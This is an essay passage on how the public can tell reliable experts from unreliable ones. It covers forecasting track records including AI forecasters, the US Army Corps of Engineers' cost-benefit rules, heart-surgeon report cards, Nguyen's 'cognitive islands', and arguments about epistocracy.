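Tetlock's results could not damage any individual expert's standing, because he had promised the experts anonymity to get them to take part. The losers, as Tetlock and colleagues put it, "were abstractions" such as hedgehogs. Readers of the book could not look up the record of a particular television commentator.

Experts as a group may have lost some standing, partly because people misread the evidence on their forecasts. An economist who does slightly worse than a simple rule at predicting growth in five years' time can still be knowledgeable about trade. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock objects to the British politician Michael Gove and the comedian John Cleese using his book to justify ignoring experts on Brexit, which he calls a "somewhat dangerous misreading". Tetlock and colleagues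 also complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

Little evidence suggests that audiences wanted the records. The economist Robin Hanson says in Cato Unbound that a large media company in Washington abandoned a project to collect pundits' records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. He adds that television stations don't usually choose their weather forecasters for accuracy. He thinks people follow pundits for entertainment and to associate themselves with someone impressive. His evidence is anecdotal, as is Gardner and Tetlock's story about the economist Kenneth Arrow. As a young statistician in the Second World War, Arrow warned his superiors that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He heard back that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

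If these stories are typical, a bad record takes away people's good reason to defer without doing much to stop them.

### A regular world and enough practice

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied experts' mistakes, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, had spent their careers on opposite sides of the argument about experts. When they tried to work out when to trust an expert's intuition, they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) treat intuition as the recognition of patterns. An expert's intuitions can therefore be reliable only if her field is regular enough to contain patterns and she has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. They don't think her confidence is a reliable guide, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one.

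Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Weather forecasters also meet both conditions, at least when they forecast the next few days. They are better at predicting temperature and rain, which they forecast routinely, than hail.

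Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither condition. Kahneman and Klein point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each grew from a fertilised egg that could have been female, and ask who could say what the twentieth century would then have looked like. The feedback is also poor. An analyst who makes a five-year forecast every five years from the age of 30 will have seen seven results by 65. She may get plenty of feedback on short-term questions, but Kahneman thinks this can make her overconfident about long-term ones.

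Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between. A published record of his predictions would have looked very accurate. Anyone who relies on a record should therefore ask whether the forecaster could have caused the outcomes.

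These conditions explain why weather forecasters are both easier to check and better at their job than political forecasters. The public scores a forecaster against the same outcomes she learns from, so if nobody can tell for five years whether a forecast was right, the public can't score it and she can't learn from it. Some experts do learn from outcomes that few outsiders see, as the nurses did. But experts who rarely see outcomes themselves have had little chance to become worth believing, so the lack of an outside test doesn't protect their authority.

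Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting a "zero-validity" task, but questions about the next few months are easier. From 2011 the research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament, which a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won. Most questions looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The team's best methods for combining forecasts put the answer on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Each year the team named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average the following year, but Tetlock and colleagues report that they didn't. Their standing came from their scores, so outsiders can agree on who the experts are without judging anyone's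 credentials.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose a forecaster claims to be right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a sceptic thinks the true figure is 70%. The sceptic will accept the claim if the forecaster does so well that someone at 70% would have had less than a 5% chance of doing it. She also wants the test to give a real 80% forecaster an 80% chance of passing. The number of forecasts she needs is roughly

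n = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. In practice this means getting about 93 right out of 120. A forecaster at 70% will do that less than one time in twenty, and one at 80% about four times in five.

The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Claimed accuracy | Sceptic's figure | Forecasts needed |
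|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | about 14 |
| 80% | 70% | about 120 |
| 80% | 78% | about 2,600 |

Comparing two real forecasters takes longer, because chance affects both records. Telling a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time would take about 230 forecasts from each, if they answer separate questions.

A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day reaches 120 forecasts in four months. Tetlock's experts made about 100 predictions each on average, slightly too few to separate individuals on this simple test, although they gave probabilities, which carry more information than right-or-wrong answers. He could conclude much more about groups. The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent. Twenty predictions that all depend on who wins one election provide little more evidence than one.

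Experts on rare events rarely build up such a record. Suppose one expert puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of 25 years without a war, and the second implies a 98% chance (0.999²⁵). If no war happens in that time, the odds in favour of the second expert rise by a factor of only 1.25. So 25 years of evidence barely helps the public choose between them, even though their estimates of one of the world's most important risks differ by a factor of ten.

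### Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

When a record is short, people can also disagree about what belongs in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, did much to develop and spread the argument that advanced AI could kill everyone, and many people who worry about this give his risk estimates great weight. A critic who went through his old writings argued that they shouldn't, because at each stage of his career he had made some dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction about technology. As a young man, for example, he had thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would probably kill everyone within about a decade.

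One objection was that this prediction should count against Yudkowsky no more than a silly school essay would. The critic replied that few young people start an organisation and devote years to a danger they have predicted, and that the old prediction closely resembled the one he was now making about AI. The critic conceded that the examples were the ones that had come to mind, were probably not a fair sample, and included one that perhaps didn't belong.

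A forecaster who is right 80% of the time gets 20 of every 100 forecasts wrong, so an opponent can fill several pages with her real mistakes, and an admirer can do the same with her successes. A tournament avoids this selective counting by fixing the questions in advance and counting every answer.

Another researcher objected that the critic was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. Developing new ideas is different from forecasting the weather, he said, and anyone who tries it will get some things wrong. He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. On this view, people should defer to Yudkowsky more about which ideas to take seriously than about exact probabilities. He also said that many people in the field had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he thought this was better evidence than anything on the critic's list. The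 critic answered that originality is different from good calibration, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

The critic has the stronger argument about the probabilities. Someone can notice a danger before anyone else and still be far too sure of it. The number of people who came to agree with Yudkowsky doesn't measure his accuracy either, since a persuasive writer can win followers whether or not he is right. But a handful of selected predictions is much too short a record to show how accurate he is, even if both sides agreed on which ones to include. They could agree, for example, that nanotechnology had not killed everyone and still disagree about what that showed about him.

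### AI forecasters

An AI system can answer far more questions than a person, so it can build up a long record quickly. Most AI forecasters are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with added software that guides them through searching for evidence and estimating a probability. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind.

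In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a company that runs a public forecasting platform, reported that people still forecast better than AI systems. It projected that AI systems could pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Parity here means that the two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable, which does not show that they are equally good.

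On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The contest had hundreds of entrants, and AI systems also came second and fifth. One season's winner may have been lucky, so three AI systems in the top five are better evidence of skill than the win itself. Even so, Telling the Future calls such contests "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

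The trading stories are weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. According to Hindustan Times, this is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but with so many traders, the top of the list will always include some very lucky ones. His firm didn't make the top five in the Cup. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, had made 6% on $100,000 since June, a much smaller return over only a few months.

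AI forecasters can also get more practice than any person. A developer can give a system a snapshot of old data, ask it about events whose outcomes are known, wipe its memory and try again with different instructions. If no hint of the outcome has leaked into the system, this largely solves Kahneman and Klein's problem of slow feedback, but it doesn't make the world more regular. When a company replaces the model inside its forecaster, customers have to decide how much of the old record still applies.

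A record on short-term questions may also not carry over to the questions people most want to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes the system gave a 7% chance and a list of reasons. A reader can judge the reasons, but nobody can score the forecast for years. The record may not carry over to conditional questions either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for the post in 2026 thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

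Evidence that users now defer to AI forecasters comes mostly from the companies that sell them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen says hedge funds have been the quickest to buy. A founder of the British company Mantic says its customers use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic has also worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for new regulation. These customers think the forecasts are worth paying for, but they may treat them as one opinion among several. Testing whether they defer would require recording what they planned to do before they saw a forecast and what they did when it conflicted with their plans.

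The hedge funds can test the source well, because they soon find out whether trades based on its forecasts make money. A government that asks how a new law would affect crime will only see what happens under the law it chooses.

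## Army engineers and heart surgeons: how experts respond to outside measurement

A weather forecaster has to forecast every day, so she can't improve her score by picking easy days. Many other experts choose part of their workload. Engineers decide which dams to propose, and surgeons decide whom to operate on. Once outsiders keep score, these experts can raise their scores by choosing different projects or patients, as well as by doing better work.

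### How the Army engineers came to count benefits

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds and runs many of the country's flood defences, harbours and river locks. It is a central case in the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a study of why public bodies come to rely on simple, objective-looking figures. The Corps came to rely on cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's total benefits, valued in dollars, with its costs.

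*Transparency is Surveillance*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2022), retells Porter's account, in which the Corps chose its projects for over a century without cost-benefit analyses, weighing different kinds of benefit in words. When the Corps did produce numbers, people generally trusted them. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter's chapter on the Corps, that trust was still usual early in the twentieth century, so the engineers had little need for a standard method.

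In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study all the country's major river basins. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps included some cost and benefit figures in the resulting reports to keep its growing programme in check. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to use formal cost-benefit analysis in its planning.

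The duty to compare benefits with costs left open how to count them, and this became a bitter dispute about 1940. Railways and utility companies, which could lose business to river barges and public hydroelectric dams, challenged the Corps. But Porter thinks the crucial fight was with other government agencies, especially the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams and canals in the western states. Another federal agency's objections are harder to dismiss than those of a railway, which has an obvious motive to dispute the value of a canal. If two agencies value an irrigated acre differently, Congress can't tell whose dam is better until both count in the same way.

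Nguyen puts more weight on Congress, whose members kept accusing the Corps of favouring one state over another. Engineers could not defend themselves by appealing to their overall judgement, because only someone with similar experience could tell whether it was honest. Calculations were a better defence because outsiders could audit them.

Porter contrasts the Corps with the French state engineers who planned roads, bridges and canals. They calculated costs and benefits too, but they came from elite state schools, had a secure place in a centralised government and faced few outsiders who could challenge them. They could treat a calculation as an aid to judgement and depart from it when they saw fit. Porter argues that experts adopt strict numerical rules when they are too weak politically to get their judgement accepted. A liking for numbers can't explain why the Americans ended up with stricter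 rules, because the French engineers also used calculations. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, adds that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up.

One objection to Porter's thesis is that the Corps wasn't weak. It had loyal supporters in Congress, where members wanted dams and harbours for their own districts. Porter described the 1936 act as an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits". In an oral-history interview published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a former official says that a congressman with a possible project in his district cares less about the cost-benefit ratio than a colleague elsewhere who doesn't want to pay for it. Legislators who distrust each other might want a strict rule even if they all trust the engineers. Porter's thesis still holds if "weak" means having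 challengers you can't ignore, but by that definition a powerful agency can be weak too.

Experts might also adopt rules because rules give better answers, as when simple statistical models out-forecast Tetlock's political experts. The official in the interview doubted that this had happened at the Corps. He said cost-benefit analysis had become more sophisticated, which made the answers look better, but he wasn't sure they were better. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't always settle disputes, either. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it has added to the gridlock over flood control in the Chehalis Basin in Washington State.

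### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon figures that November. Surgeons who take the sickest patients will lose more of them, so the states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were. But they could adjust only for what the records showed, and a surgeon can see things a record may leave out, such as how much damage a patient's diabetes has done.

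This gives surgeons a way to improve their published death rates without saving more patients. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients who could have a bypass. Eighty have a 2% risk of dying if she operates. The other twenty are sicker in a way the records don't show, and their risk is 10% with surgery and 20% without it. If she operates on all 100, she can expect 3.6 deaths. If she operates only on the eighty, her published death rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, but the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises to 5.6.

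Surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the adjustment were right on average. A surgeon with a true death rate of 2% has about a one in twenty chance of losing five or more of her next hundred patients through bad luck alone. That could ruin her reputation, while an equally lucky run would help it less.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether surgeons and hospitals behaved this way. They used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They followed everyone who had a bypass and about 1.77 million people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons could not select the heart attack patients as they could the bypass patients, so changes in the heart attack patients' health would show whether older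 heart patients in general were getting healthier.

As a measure of how ill patients already were, the researchers used hospital spending on them in the previous year. The average changed as follows between 1990 and 1994:

| | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

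Heart attack patients' health changed similarly across states, but bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards. After controlling for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states.

Heart attack patients also became more likely to have a bypass within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of about 13%. Healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon. Both groups also waited longer for treatment. Seriously ill patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers took as a rough stand-in for good ones, so this change was probably for the better.

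Hospital spending on heart attack patients in the following year rose by about 4%, though the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their three neighbours. Readmissions for heart failure fell slightly among the healthier patients but rose by about two percentage points among the sicker ones, compared with an average of around 9% for all heart attack patients. Deaths among the sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points when the researchers assumed that the New York report cards took effect in 1993, when they included surgeons' names, but there was no detectable rise when they assumed a 1991 start. The researchers concluded that report cards had done patients more harm than good, at least in the short run.

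Earlier research on New York had reached the opposite conclusion. Dranove and colleagues cite Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998), who found dramatic improvements in care. Others found that badly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones gained business. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier research had, they too found a fall in deaths of about one percentage point within a year. They attribute this fall to surgeons choosing healthier patients.

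That explanation is convincing, because anyone who counts only bypass patients will miss the people surgeons turned away. It doesn't rule out that some surgeons also got better. Only about a quarter of bypass operations on older people were for heart attack patients, so a benefit to the rest could have gone unnoticed. Only two states had report cards, so some other change in New York or Pennsylvania could also have distorted the results, although the rise in heart failure among sicker patients held up when the researchers allowed for a separate trend in those states. The data also stop in 1994, before bad surgeons had much time to retrain or give up bypass surgery.

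According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a more recent review, reluctance to take high-risk patients is the most consistently documented side effect of publishing results. In one survey, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on a patient at equal risk with a torn aorta, whose surgical results would not be published. Surgeons may say this because they dislike report cards, but the Medicare records suggest that many of them were in fact reluctant.

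A measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target, a problem named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A surgeon's low death rate is a fairly good sign of skill as long as nobody is trying to lower it for show. Similarly, a high score on a defective AI benchmark can reflect the defects more than the system's ability. As a partial remedy, Dranove and colleagues suggest that states report on everyone with an illness, not just those who had an operation. A hospital could then no longer improve its figures by refusing to operate on patients it had already admitted.

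### Reasons that outsiders can't follow

The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned in her 2002 BBC lectures that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". Nguyen thinks the damage often goes further. A doctor who acts on instinct and then invents an official-sounding reason for the paperwork at least gives the treatment she thinks best. If overseers can check her paperwork, she has to limit herself to treatments she can genuinely justify to them. Eventually she may stop using her instinct and choose whatever is easiest to justify.

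Nguyen's example is the US National Endowment for the Arts. Its critics in Congress accused it of misusing public money because plays it had supported sold badly. It could have answered that the plays were brilliant or daring, but members of Congress couldn't have told a sincere judgement from a favour to a friend. The endowment could protect itself by considering only plays that would sell respectably and then choosing the best of them. Or it could fund the plays likely to sell the most tickets, in which case it would no longer need anyone who knows about theatre.

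American law schools went through a similar change, according to research that Nguyen cites. When a magazine began ranking the schools, administrators weighed their school's rank against their other goals. Within a decade, most administrators seem to have made the rank their main goal.

The argument depends on experts having good reasons that they can't explain to outsiders. Nguyen points to paediatricians who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill. The nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example sensed infections before the blood tests came back, but they would have struggled to give their reasons on a form. Nguyen argues that the more experts must stick to reasons they can state, the more they have to reason like beginners.

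Surgeons' report cards fit this argument only partly. A published death rate checks results rather than reasoning, and Nguyen considers such checks less intrusive because experts can choose how to get the result. Outsiders also don't need medical training to see that survival matters. But the state's adjustment may not account for a surgeon's excellent reason to operate on a very sick patient. More detailed records might fix that, but they would help the arts endowment much less, because ticket sales measure the wrong thing even when counted accurately.

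The US State Department's ratings of how well countries fight sex trafficking have the same fault. Nguyen, citing the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, reports that the department counts arrests and convictions of traffickers. If a government reduces trafficking by giving poor people better jobs, it will have fewer traffickers to convict and will seem to be failing.

Nguyen accepts the objection that bias and self-dealing go unseen if nobody makes experts explain themselves. When experts do something that outsiders can't understand, they may be acting on a reason only they can see, or they may be giving grants to old classmates. Experts may also hide disagreements for what they believe is the public's own good. Moore (2018) quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues keep their doubts about globalisation out of public debate so as not to give "ammunition to the barbarians",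 meaning people who don't understand the gains from trade. Moore observes that this strategy can't work if the audience knows about it.

Even a measure that experts can manipulate may help to expose them. The campaign group Environmental Defense published an affidavit about a seven-year, $50 million Corps study of whether to enlarge locks on the upper Mississippi. The affidavit claimed that senior officials were determined to tell Congress the project was justified, whatever their own economists and engineers thought. If the claim is true, requiring a cost-benefit analysis didn't keep the officials honest, but it did force them to produce figures that their own staff could dispute. If they had only had to say that bigger locks were a good idea in their professional judgement, exposing them would have been much harder.

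Nguyen would prefer experts to answer to other experts where possible, since they are less likely to misunderstand what they see. For example, one philosophy department could mark a sample of another's essays. That would reassure someone who trusts philosophers in general, but not a legislator who suspects that all philosophy is nonsense. Surgeons seem to like the idea. According to *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, 90% of heart and chest surgeons who answered one questionnaire thought that someone should collect individual results but not publish them. They may have feared that the public would misread the figures or wanted to protect bad colleagues, and a patient can't easily tell which.

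Nguyen is right that outside measurement can make experts worse at their work, but this doesn't show that experts should be exempt from it. The case for leaving experts alone is strongest when their private reasons are good, and outsiders usually ask for a measure because they have begun to doubt those reasons. The decision to measure should depend instead on whether outsiders can recognise success, as they can when a bridge stays up. In the fields that Nguyen calls cognitive islands, where only experts can recognise good work, outsiders who can't pick the right expert will probably pick the wrong measure too.

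### Who controls the measure

People no longer believe the Corps's estimates simply because the Corps made them, though it kept its official role and its staff still do the calculations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate*, the Corps asks Congress to authorise a large water project if the benefits to the national economy exceed the costs. Much of the engineers' old authority has therefore passed to whoever sets the rules for counting those benefits and costs.

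The discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit is worth than an immediate one, shows how much power this is. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate r, the benefits are worth

5 × [1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵⁰] / r

million dollars today. That comes to about $129 million at 3% and $69 million at 7%, so the same dam passes easily at one rate and fails badly at the other. Nobody has learned anything new about the river.

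Officials outside the Corps write many of these rules. According to GAO, which audits government agencies for Congress, the rules include a presidential order, circulars from the White House budget office and a set of federal guidelines from 1983. Interest groups argue over the rules as they once argued over the engineers' estimates. The trade magazine Professional Mariner reports on a study released by the National Waterways Foundation, which complained that the Corps counts only savings in transport costs when it assesses navigation projects and ignores their other benefits.

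Surgeons lost less authority over their patients than the checking claim suggests. According to *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of English heart surgery, patients don't generally use published results to make decisions. American cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said in a survey that they don't discuss surgeons' scores with their patients. Most patients seem to have kept deferring to their surgeons while the surgeons changed whom they would operate on. Insurers and large employers do use published death rates to decide which hospitals and doctors to include in their networks. The profession lost its position as the only judge of who is a good surgeon, mainly to state agencies and the organizations that pay for care.

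In Britain, surgeons tried to keep control of the measure. After an inquiry into children's deaths following heart surgery in Bristol, political pressure led their professional society to publish results for every consultant heart surgeon in the country. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, the society didn't give exact death rates, only whether each surgeon's rate fell within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. If the average death rate were 2%, the average surgeon would lose 6 of 300 patients, but one who lost around 15 would still meet the standard. It was too lenient to warn patients about any but the very worst surgeons. The *Guardian* then used freedom of information law to get surgeons' death rates from hospitals and published them, some without adjusting for how ill the patients were, which made surgeons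 who took the hardest cases look bad.

Comparing doctors fairly requires a statistical model of each patient's risk of death. Patients can understand the published score, but few can judge the model, so they have to trust the statisticians behind it. If the model underestimates the danger to the sickest patients, doctors who treat them will look incompetent. According to *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention*, heart surgeons in the UK tested one model, EuroSCORE II, and found that it predicted deaths poorly in emergency operations. The surgeons had a professional interest in finding fault with the model, but they were also among the few people who could check it.

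## Rule by the wise: no agreed test and no agreed expert

Patients who can't judge a surgeon's risk model can still see who survived, and nearly everyone agrees that surviving is good. Citizens who want the wisest people to govern have a harder time judging results, because they disagree about what good government would achieve. Supporters of epistocracy, the philosophical term for rule by those who know best, have to explain how everyone else would recognise the people who know best, and why those people's knowledge would give others a duty to obey them.

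### The ship and the arbitrator

Plato thought philosophers should rule, and in the *Republic* he uses a ship to explain why cities think them useless. The captain is bigger and stronger than his crew, but is deaf, sees badly and knows little about sailing. In Sententiae Antiquae's *Choosing a Captain on the Ship of Fools* (2021), a translation of the passage, every sailor thinks he should steer, though none has learned how or can name a teacher. Some say that nobody can teach steering, and are ready to cut down anyone who disagrees. In the summary given by *Introduction and Analysis*, a commentary on the dialogue, the sailors drug the captain, tie him up and take the ship if they can't get the helm. They call anyone who joins the mutiny a good pilot, and the true pilot, who has to watch the winds and the stars, a fool and a stargazer.

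Plato's ship comparison makes his case look easier than it is. The sailors could find out whether the stargazer can navigate by giving him the helm for a week and seeing whether he reached port, but they don't because each of them wants the helm for himself. They also presumably agree on the port, while citizens argue about where to go as well as how to get there. Knowing how to reach Rhodes doesn't tell a pilot whether the ship ought to go there. If half the citizens care most about freedom and half about safety, they will disagree about whether a ruler who trades freedom for safety is ruling well.

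The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that self-interest kept such arguments going. In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), he says that mathematics is free from dispute because the truth about how figures compare doesn't conflict with anyone's interests. Where learning affects people's rights and profits, they can dispute everything, and they reject reason as often as it goes against them. This fits the sailors, whose argument about navigation is mostly about who gets to be captain.

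In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people can settle a dispute without finding a wiser man, by agreeing to accept an arbitrator's verdict. Even experts make mistakes in sums, he says, and a sum isn't correct just because many people have approved it. Without an arbitrator, two people who disagree about an account will come to blows or never settle it. Each may say that right reason should decide, but mean only his own reason. Hobbes compares such people to card players who, after the dealer has turned up the trump suit, insist that trumps are whichever suit they hold most of.

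The arbitrator's authority comes from his office, so his ruling binds the parties even if his arithmetic is poor. People who can't agree on who is wisest may still agree on an arbitrator, since they could draw lots to choose one. If they disagree only about a sum, they could also add up the figures again together.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if novices have no test of expertise they can apply in it and it has no links to another field where they do have one.

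Particle physics meets only the first condition. A novice can't tell good particle physics from nonsense, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors and bombs work. So the novice can trust the engineers, and can trust the physicists because the engineers do. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. Such evidence also gives outsiders a reason to trust a field's credentials. Planes rarely crash, so a passenger can trust a licensed aeronautical engineer whose work he can't follow.

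Moral advice seems to have no outside test. Someone with bad morals won't recognise a wise person's advice as good, and a false moral theory doesn't cause an obvious failure like a collapsed bridge. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely "islands", fields whose experts outsiders can't test, and perhaps philosophy is too, though he says isolation comes in degrees. High finance may have been nearly an island before the American mortgage crash. Outsiders could see that the experts had failed only after losing their money.

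Rulers face some questions that have an agreed test and others that don't. Anyone can look up whether unemployment fell, even if economists argue about the cause. Whether the fall was worth a rise in prices is partly a moral question, and people can't settle it by looking at unemployment figures. A ruler with a superb record of creating jobs has therefore shown skill at creating them, but not wisdom about what to sacrifice for them.

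The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded from this problem that nobody can use moral experts, even if they exist. As Nguyen reports his argument, telling good moral reasoning from bad requires a skill that novices lack, so only moral experts can recognise other moral experts, and they don't need the advice. Nguyen adds that the argument works only if morality has no links to a field with a public test. Otherwise novices could find moral experts in the way they find physicists.

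Nguyen argues that it is a mistake to divide people into complete novices and experts who need no help. Trained musicians often ask each other for advice, for example about which singing teacher to hire. In one of his moral cases, a teacher has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism, so she follows the advice of a friend who usually sees in moments what takes her a month to work out. In another, a man who knows that his jokes about race sometimes hurt people asks a friend, whose judgement he trusts on other moral matters, whether a Halloween costume is offensive. These people know enough to choose an adviser but can still benefit from one. Cholbi's argument is more troubling for macroeconomics, if that is an island, because many voters admit to knowing nothing about it.

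If people judge advisers by whether the advisers agree with them, they should be able to find equals but never superiors, since every disagreement will look like the adviser's mistake. Nguyen replies that people can also consider how the agreement came about. A student whose supervisor keeps producing arguments that change her mind, and make her old views look naive, has reason to think the supervisor is the better judge. Viehoff makes a similar point about decisions made in a hurry. If you and a colleague often disagree at first, and you usually adopt her view after thinking it over, you can identify her as the better judge under time pressure.

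This answer shows that people can look up to an adviser on an island, but not that they will look up to the right one. A clever sophist also changes people's minds and makes their old views look naive. People who join cults may well describe their conversion in the same words the student uses.

Nguyen calls this problem a runaway echo chamber. A person relies on advisers to check his moral judgement, but uses that same judgement to choose them, and has no independent way to check either. If his judgement is bad enough, he will choose advisers who make it worse, as when a member of the Ku Klux Klan chooses a moral guide. Their agreement then makes him more confident. This can happen even if nobody has lied to him and he hasn't been lazy.

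A small model shows how good a person's judgement has to be to avoid the trap. Suppose that moral questions have yes-or-no answers, that a person gets a fraction a of them right and an adviser a fraction r, and that their errors are independent. They will agree with probability

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With made-up figures for two people and two advisers, this gives:

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 10% of the time |
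|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 42% |
| 40% | 42% | 58% |

If each defers to the adviser who agrees with him more often, the person at 60% will tend to pick the good adviser and rise to 90%, while the person at 40% will tend to pick the bad one and fall to 10%. Comparing more answers before choosing makes both outcomes more likely, so diligence helps people with fair judgement but leaves those with poor judgement worse off. Neither person can tell which group he belongs to. The model also overstates how well people with fair judgement would do, because people who grow up together tend to share mistakes. Even someone who is usually right may agree most with people who are wrong about the same things.

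Epistocracy needs a way to identify experts that people on all sides will accept. It isn't enough for individuals to find good advisers. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that morality has nothing like an eye test to show whose moral judgment is good. Nguyen thinks the problem of agreeing on experts is insurmountable on a cognitive island. Strong conservatives and strong liberals can't settle a dispute about health care by asking the experts, because they would ask different ones. Even people who agree on who counts as an economist may disagree about which economists to trust.

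### Must everyone accept that the wise are wise?

The philosopher David Estlund, who introduced the term "epistocracy" for rule by the wise, argues against it in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that a minority may know them best, but he denies that this gives the minority authority over anyone. Under his acceptability requirement, nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, which roughly means all reasonable ones. Any claim that a particular group is wisest will be open to some qualified objection, so it can't justify the group's rule even if it is true.

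Estlund applies this to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education may well improve political judgement. But educated people might also tend to be richer, or to share some prejudice that does more harm than their education does good. Even if a government corrected for every bias it knew about, a citizen could reasonably suspect others.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, one of the critics Viehoff cites, objects that this suspicion applies just as well to equal votes. The majority might have some undiscovered prejudice that the educated minority lacks. If a possible undiscovered bias is enough to reject Mill's scheme, it is also enough to reject democracy, and a country has to use some scheme.

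He also asks whose views are qualified. Estlund doesn't think a government has to justify itself to Nazis. In a country where nearly everyone is a Nazi, the few who aren't could correctly claim to know better, and the requirement wouldn't stop them from ruling on that basis. Estlund might be happy with this result, but then he accepts epistocracy in at least one case and needs to say much more about which views count as qualified. A divided society will have trouble agreeing on that too, so the requirement partly brings back the dispute it was meant to avoid.

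Lippert-Rasmussen's own, more modest argument against epistocracy is that experts might choose the best policy and still achieve less, because people make more effort to carry out decisions they had a part in. For example, the experts' plan for a drought might cut water use by 30% if everyone followed it, and the voters' plan by 20%. If half the public followed the experts' plan, it would save 15%, while the voters' plan would save 18% if 90% followed it. This is a reason to prefer democracy even where everyone can see who the experts are, but only if compliance differs enough to outweigh the experts' better policy.

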